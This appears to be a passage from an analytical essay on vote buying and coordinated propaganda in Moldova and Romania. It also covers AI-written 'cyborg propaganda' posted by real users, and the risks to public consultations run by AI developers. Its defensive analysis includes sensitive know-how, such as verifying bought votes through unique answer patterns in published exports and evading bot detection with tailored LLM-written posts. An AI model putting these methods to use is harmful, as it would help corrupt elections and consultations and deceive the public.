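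The network recruited people on the messaging app Telegram. It opened accounts for them at Promsvyazbank, a Russian state-owned bank under Western sanctions, and chatbots explained how to get their payments through the bank's app. Police told DW that people received about €100 for a vote, and that the network also paid for their relatives' votes. Ten days before the vote, Telegram blocked 15 channels and 95 chatbots linked to Shor's political bloc, according to DFRLab's *Malign interference in Moldova ahead of presidential election and European referendum* (2024).

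Police said they had identified about 138,000 citizens whose accounts received the money, which came to $15 million in September and $24 million in October, or about $280 per person (RFE/RL). Moldova's prime minister later gave a figure of nearly €200 million for the whole of 2024 (Kyiv Independent, *Russia spends nearly $220 million to rig Moldova's election*). That is about five times the police figure, and he may have been counting more than bank transfers.

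The number of votes is even less certain. President Maia Sandu said on election night that the network had aimed to buy up to 300,000. *Russian Interference Nearly Overwhelmed Moldovan Presidential Election-Referendum Vote*, from the Polish think tank PISM, cites an official estimate that the network bought about that many. At €100 each, 300,000 votes would have cost roughly $32 million, which fits the police figures. But the estimate doesn't show that the people who took the money voted as promised.

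All these figures come from a government that wanted a yes vote. The best independent evidence comes from two reporters at the newspaper Ziarul de Gardă, who spent four months inside the network with hidden cameras and false identities. According to the European Press Prize, the network opened Promsvyazbank accounts for both reporters, to pay them for voting no and voting for a presidential candidate chosen in Moscow. One of them, Măriuța Nistor, received 30,000 roubles (about $300), close to the average in the police figures. A court later convicted three people the reporters had exposed and gave them suspended sentences, as Nistor reported in *„Tanti Raia” și alți doi protagoniști ai investigației „În Slujba Moscovei”, condamnați* (2026). Shor denies any wrongdoing.

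The yes side won with 50.46% in the early count, a lead of about 14,000 among 1.5 million ballots, and the final result was slightly closer. Sandu won 42% in the first round of the presidential vote and won the run-off on 3 November. The network lost both votes, but its payments may have come very close to changing the referendum result. If all 138,000 people voted no and would otherwise have stayed at home, the yes side would have won about 56% without them. If most of them already opposed the EU, or took the money and voted yes, the payments changed much less.

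### What Moldova changed before the 2025 election

Moldova held a parliamentary election on 28 September 2025. *Republic of Moldova Parliamentary Elections 28 September 2025* (2026), by ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, describes most of the changes in the table. PISM reports the fine.

| Measure | What Moldova or its partners did | Result or weakness |
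|---|---|---|
| Fines | Introduced a €1,900 fine for selling a vote, before the 2024 run-off | Made selling a vote cost far more than the usual payment, for anyone who got caught |
| Criminal law | Made it an offence to promise voters a benefit, and raised penalties | Many people told observers that this deterred vote buying |
| Tracing payments | Coordinated police, prosecutors, anti-corruption and tax officials | 848 searches and 122 detentions in three months |
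| Contact with platforms | Sent about 1,000 requests to take down content | Platforms did not act on most of them |
| Public warnings | Warned voters about the apps recruiters used and about Russian interference | Officials rarely published facts to counter specific rumours |
| Foreign help | The European Commission held weekly meetings between platforms and civic groups | Platforms responded faster near the end of the campaign |

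TikTok said it had removed more than 100,000 fake accounts. The authorities blocked over 100 fake news websites in the last days of the campaign, according to EDMO's *Republic of Moldava two days before the elections* (2025).

Sandu's Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS) won 50.2% of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats, down from 63. Its nearest rival finished about 26 points behind, so vote buying on the scale of 2024 could not have changed which party came first, but it could have changed who governed. Another 138,000 votes for the opposition parties that entered parliament would have cut PAS's share to about 46% and probably left it without a majority.

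The countermeasures may therefore have mattered, but we can't tell how much. ODIHR's evidence that police work reduced vote buying is mostly the opinion of people its observers interviewed, and the observers also found that extensive vote buying continued. Voters were also deciding different questions in the two elections, and a Moldovan who voted against the EU in 2024 might still have preferred PAS to its opponents in 2025.

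The network also paid for propaganda. DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) draws on undercover work by the BBC and Ziarul de Gardă, which found that the network had recruited about 200 "InfoLeaders" by August 2025. Russian-speaking managers set them a daily quota of posts or comments, and a Telegram bot collected the links to these, which determined each person's pay. The managers told recruits to personalise their messages but copy the hashtags exactly. They sometimes misspelled the hashtags deliberately to track how far the posts spread.

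DFRLab collected 28,708 posts from 253 of the network's accounts. The posts had 55 million views in total, or about 1,900 each. That is a much larger audience than the Chinese campaign about data centres reached, although views don't show that anyone changed their mind. The InfoLeaders were real people, but they posted from inauthentic accounts, most of which platforms had removed by the week of the election.

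### Excluding parties two days before the vote

After the election commission refused to register several parties tied to Shor, the managers told at least some recruits to support another party, Moldova Mare, and to delete traces of the earlier ones. On 26 September, two days before the vote, the commission cancelled Moldova Mare's registration, citing undeclared money, foreign funding and bribery. The courts rejected the party's final appeal a few hours before polls closed.

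On the same day, the commission removed the candidates of another party, Heart of Moldova, from the list of the opposition Patriotic Bloc. The intelligence service said the party had received about €1.2 million from Shor's organisation. The Supreme Court held that a temporary measure required a plausible allegation, not the level of proof needed for a criminal conviction.

ODIHR accepts that Moldova had a legitimate reason to fight illegal funding but says the timing limited the parties' right to an effective remedy. It also criticises the commission for deciding some contentious issues along partisan lines and for opening fewer polling stations for voters from Transnistria, a breakaway region where Russian troops are stationed. Some opposition politicians complained that the government used its campaign against disinformation to present them as a threat to peace.

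These exclusions make it harder to credit the other defences with the result, because voters could no longer choose some of the parties the network might have helped. They also show the danger of judging a group by its supporters. DFRLab's data shows that the network promoted Moldova Mare, but a hostile government could also promote a party to discredit it, just as it could post crude fake comments in a consultation to discredit the side they support. Before excluding a group, an organiser would need evidence that it took part in the scheme, such as the payments Moldova's investigators said they had found.

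### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 23% of the vote, after polling at about 3% two weeks earlier. He declared no campaign spending, but videos promoting him had spread widely on TikTok.

According to intelligence documents that Romania's president declassified on 4 December, about 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active in the last two weeks of the campaign, and one TikTok user had paid $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. In a separate paid campaign, influencers described an ideal president without naming anyone, and commenters named Georgescu. Romanian journalists reported that the tax authority had traced the money for that campaign to the National Liberal Party, which was in government and had its own candidate. Some of the money that helped Georgescu may therefore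 have come from a domestic rival.

On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. Romanians abroad had already started voting. According to the president's office, the court found that opaque use of social media algorithms and unlabelled advertising had each given one candidate a substantial advantage, and that this candidate had flagrantly broken the campaign finance law (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*).

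None of these grounds requires a foreign culprit. In November 2026 President Nicușor Dan, who won the 2025 rerun, said that Russian interference was not the legal basis for the annulment. Hours later he clarified that Moscow had nevertheless tried to manipulate the election (Elbers, 2026, *2024*).

The public evidence that Russia directed the TikTok campaign for Georgescu is mostly circumstantial. DFRLab found that his supporters, like the Moldovan network, used Telegram groups to organise people by region and teach them how to personalise videos. It considers these methods part of a pro-Kremlin playbook, but a Romanian marketing agency could use them too. In September 2025 prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plan for violence after the annulment and also described Russian online operations in Romania. A conviction for the alleged plan wouldn't establish who ran the TikTok campaign.

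The president's office concedes that the court's evidence was "incomplete at the time of the ruling", but says that later checks confirmed the indications the court relied on. It also argues that Georgescu's jump from 3% to 23% shows that the distorted campaign changed the result. But the jump shows only that he gained support quickly or that the polls had missed it, not how much of his support came from illegal promotion.

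In September 2026 Dan's office was still preparing a report on the annulment and Russian influence, according to Digi24's *Nicușor Dan a explicat „miza” raportului despre anularea alegerilor din 2024* (2026). By the second anniversary of the annulment, in December, officials had still not fully explained who had intervened, how, and on what scale. Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) argues that each side has offered its own arguments in place of an explanation, while trust in institutions has fallen and society has become more divided.

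Critics of the annulment include people who had reason to fear a Georgescu presidency. Elena Lasconi, who lost her place in the run-off against him when the election was annulled, called the decision the most miserable violation of democracy in Romania (Digi24, *Elena Lasconi, la doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*, 2026). The court's current president, Simina Tănăsescu, defends the ruling, saying it alerted the world to the risks of digital technology and AI (Ilie, *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*, 2026).

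The lost trust could have causes other than the annulment. A candidate who said he had spent nothing won the first round, and it remains unclear what state institutions knew about his campaign before the vote. Letting the run-off go ahead would also have angered many people. But the court annulled the result before it could show voters a complete case, and two years later the state still hasn't published one.

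### Real people posting messages that AI wrote

Platforms could find and remove the Moldovan InfoLeaders' inauthentic accounts. An operator can avoid such removals by having real supporters post under their own names, which Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) call "cyborg propaganda" in *Puppets or partners?*.

An organiser sends one instruction through an app, for example to oppose a tax bill. A language model writes a different message for each user, based on that person's background and earlier posts. The user approves the message with a tap or two and posts it. The software can track which messages do well and use them to improve the next batch. Philip Morris's comment-writing site did part of this, but it asked visitors for their views first and did not tailor the comments to their past writing.

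Bot detection fails because a real person runs each account, often one they have used for years, and the posts contain no copied text. Identity checks fail too, as they do with paid voters. Kunst and colleagues argue that the deception lies in hiding the central direction, which makes the messages look like independent opinions.

Kunst and colleagues cite an investigation into LogiVote, a commercial platform that writes a unique comment for each user to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. The investigation shows that such tools are on sale, but not that they change votes. Kunst and colleagues say their case for regulation doesn't depend on showing that the tools change votes.

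There is also a good argument for such tools. A shopkeeper who writes badly may hold a strong opinion, and a small campaign group may need coordination to be heard over paid advertising. Kunst and colleagues accept this in principle, but they want small groups to have access on similar terms to rich ones, users to see who is paying and be able to change the text substantially, and the operator to be identifiable. They think the commercial platforms meet none of these conditions.

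Their main proposal is to make the companies that run such platforms register like political campaign committees and disclose their funding. This targets the companies, which need an app, customers and a bank account, and leaves users free to speak. The rule would do little against a foreign government that runs its own app from abroad. The organiser of a consultation could ask participants whether anyone had paid them or suggested their answers. Paid participants could lie, but some people who thought they had joined an ordinary campaign would probably tell the truth.

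### Secret votes and public data

In a secret ballot, a voter can take a buyer's €100 and vote the other way, so the buyer must either pay people it can't check or persuade them to break the secrecy. In Moldova's 2025 election, observers from the civic group Promo-LEX reported 273 cases of photographed ballots and other breaches of secrecy (Moldpres' *Promo-LEX observers reported about a thousand incidents during parliamentary voting*). ODIHR noted that video cameras in polling stations were not always placed in a way that protected secrecy.

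Vote buyers can check votes much more easily in an online consultation, because people vote at home and can send a screenshot or let the buyer watch. Publishing the voting records makes checking easier still, even without names. Polis's exported files contain each anonymous participant's vote on every statement they saw. A buyer could tell a recruit to vote against one rule and also dictate their answers to ten statements the buyer doesn't care about. With agree, disagree and pass as options, those ten answers have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible patterns. The buyer could assign a different, unusual pattern to each of 200 recruits, wait for the export, and pay only those whose pattern appears with the required vote.

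The Taiwanese case suggests letting people privately change their votes after sending a screenshot, but this remedy would also fail because the published file would reveal their final votes.

Yet outside auditors need these records to find suspicious votes and recount without them. If the organiser publishes only totals, the public has to trust it to do this honestly.

National elections handle the conflict by publishing results for groups of voters. Moldova released the results of every polling station and scans of the signed counts, so outsiders could add up the totals and look for odd results. About 1.6 million votes were spread over 2,274 stations, or roughly 700 per station, which is enough to hide how an individual voted. A consultation could similarly publish the totals for each statement and opinion group, if the groups are large. It could give the full records to several independent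 auditors, who would report their findings without releasing the records. The public would then have to trust the auditors, but a buyer could no longer use a public file to check whether the people it paid had followed instructions.

### When the vote is small

Buying votes in an AI developer's consultation would be cheap. In an earlier example, 200 hostile votes cut a statement's support from 60% to 50%. At Moldova's price of €100 a vote, those votes would cost about €20,000. The developer has no police force to search houses or trace payments, and campaign finance laws probably wouldn't apply to a survey about a chatbot. Many participants might see nothing wrong with taking the money, since survey companies already pay them.

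On the other hand, a developer can throw out a suspect result far more easily than Romania could. It has no office to fill, and its existing rules can stay in force while it recruits a new panel. A rerun might take a few weeks and should use different participants, because anyone bribed in the first round would probably accept a second payment.

The developer should announce before voting starts what evidence would justify a rerun and who will judge that evidence, preferably someone outside the company. Otherwise, the developer could use a rerun to reject answers it doesn't like. Romania's court had to act with the run-off only two days away, but a developer can take a month to investigate and publish its evidence before ordering a rerun.

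It should also limit the number of reruns, because an attacker that prefers the existing rules could pay a few people to vote suspiciously each time.
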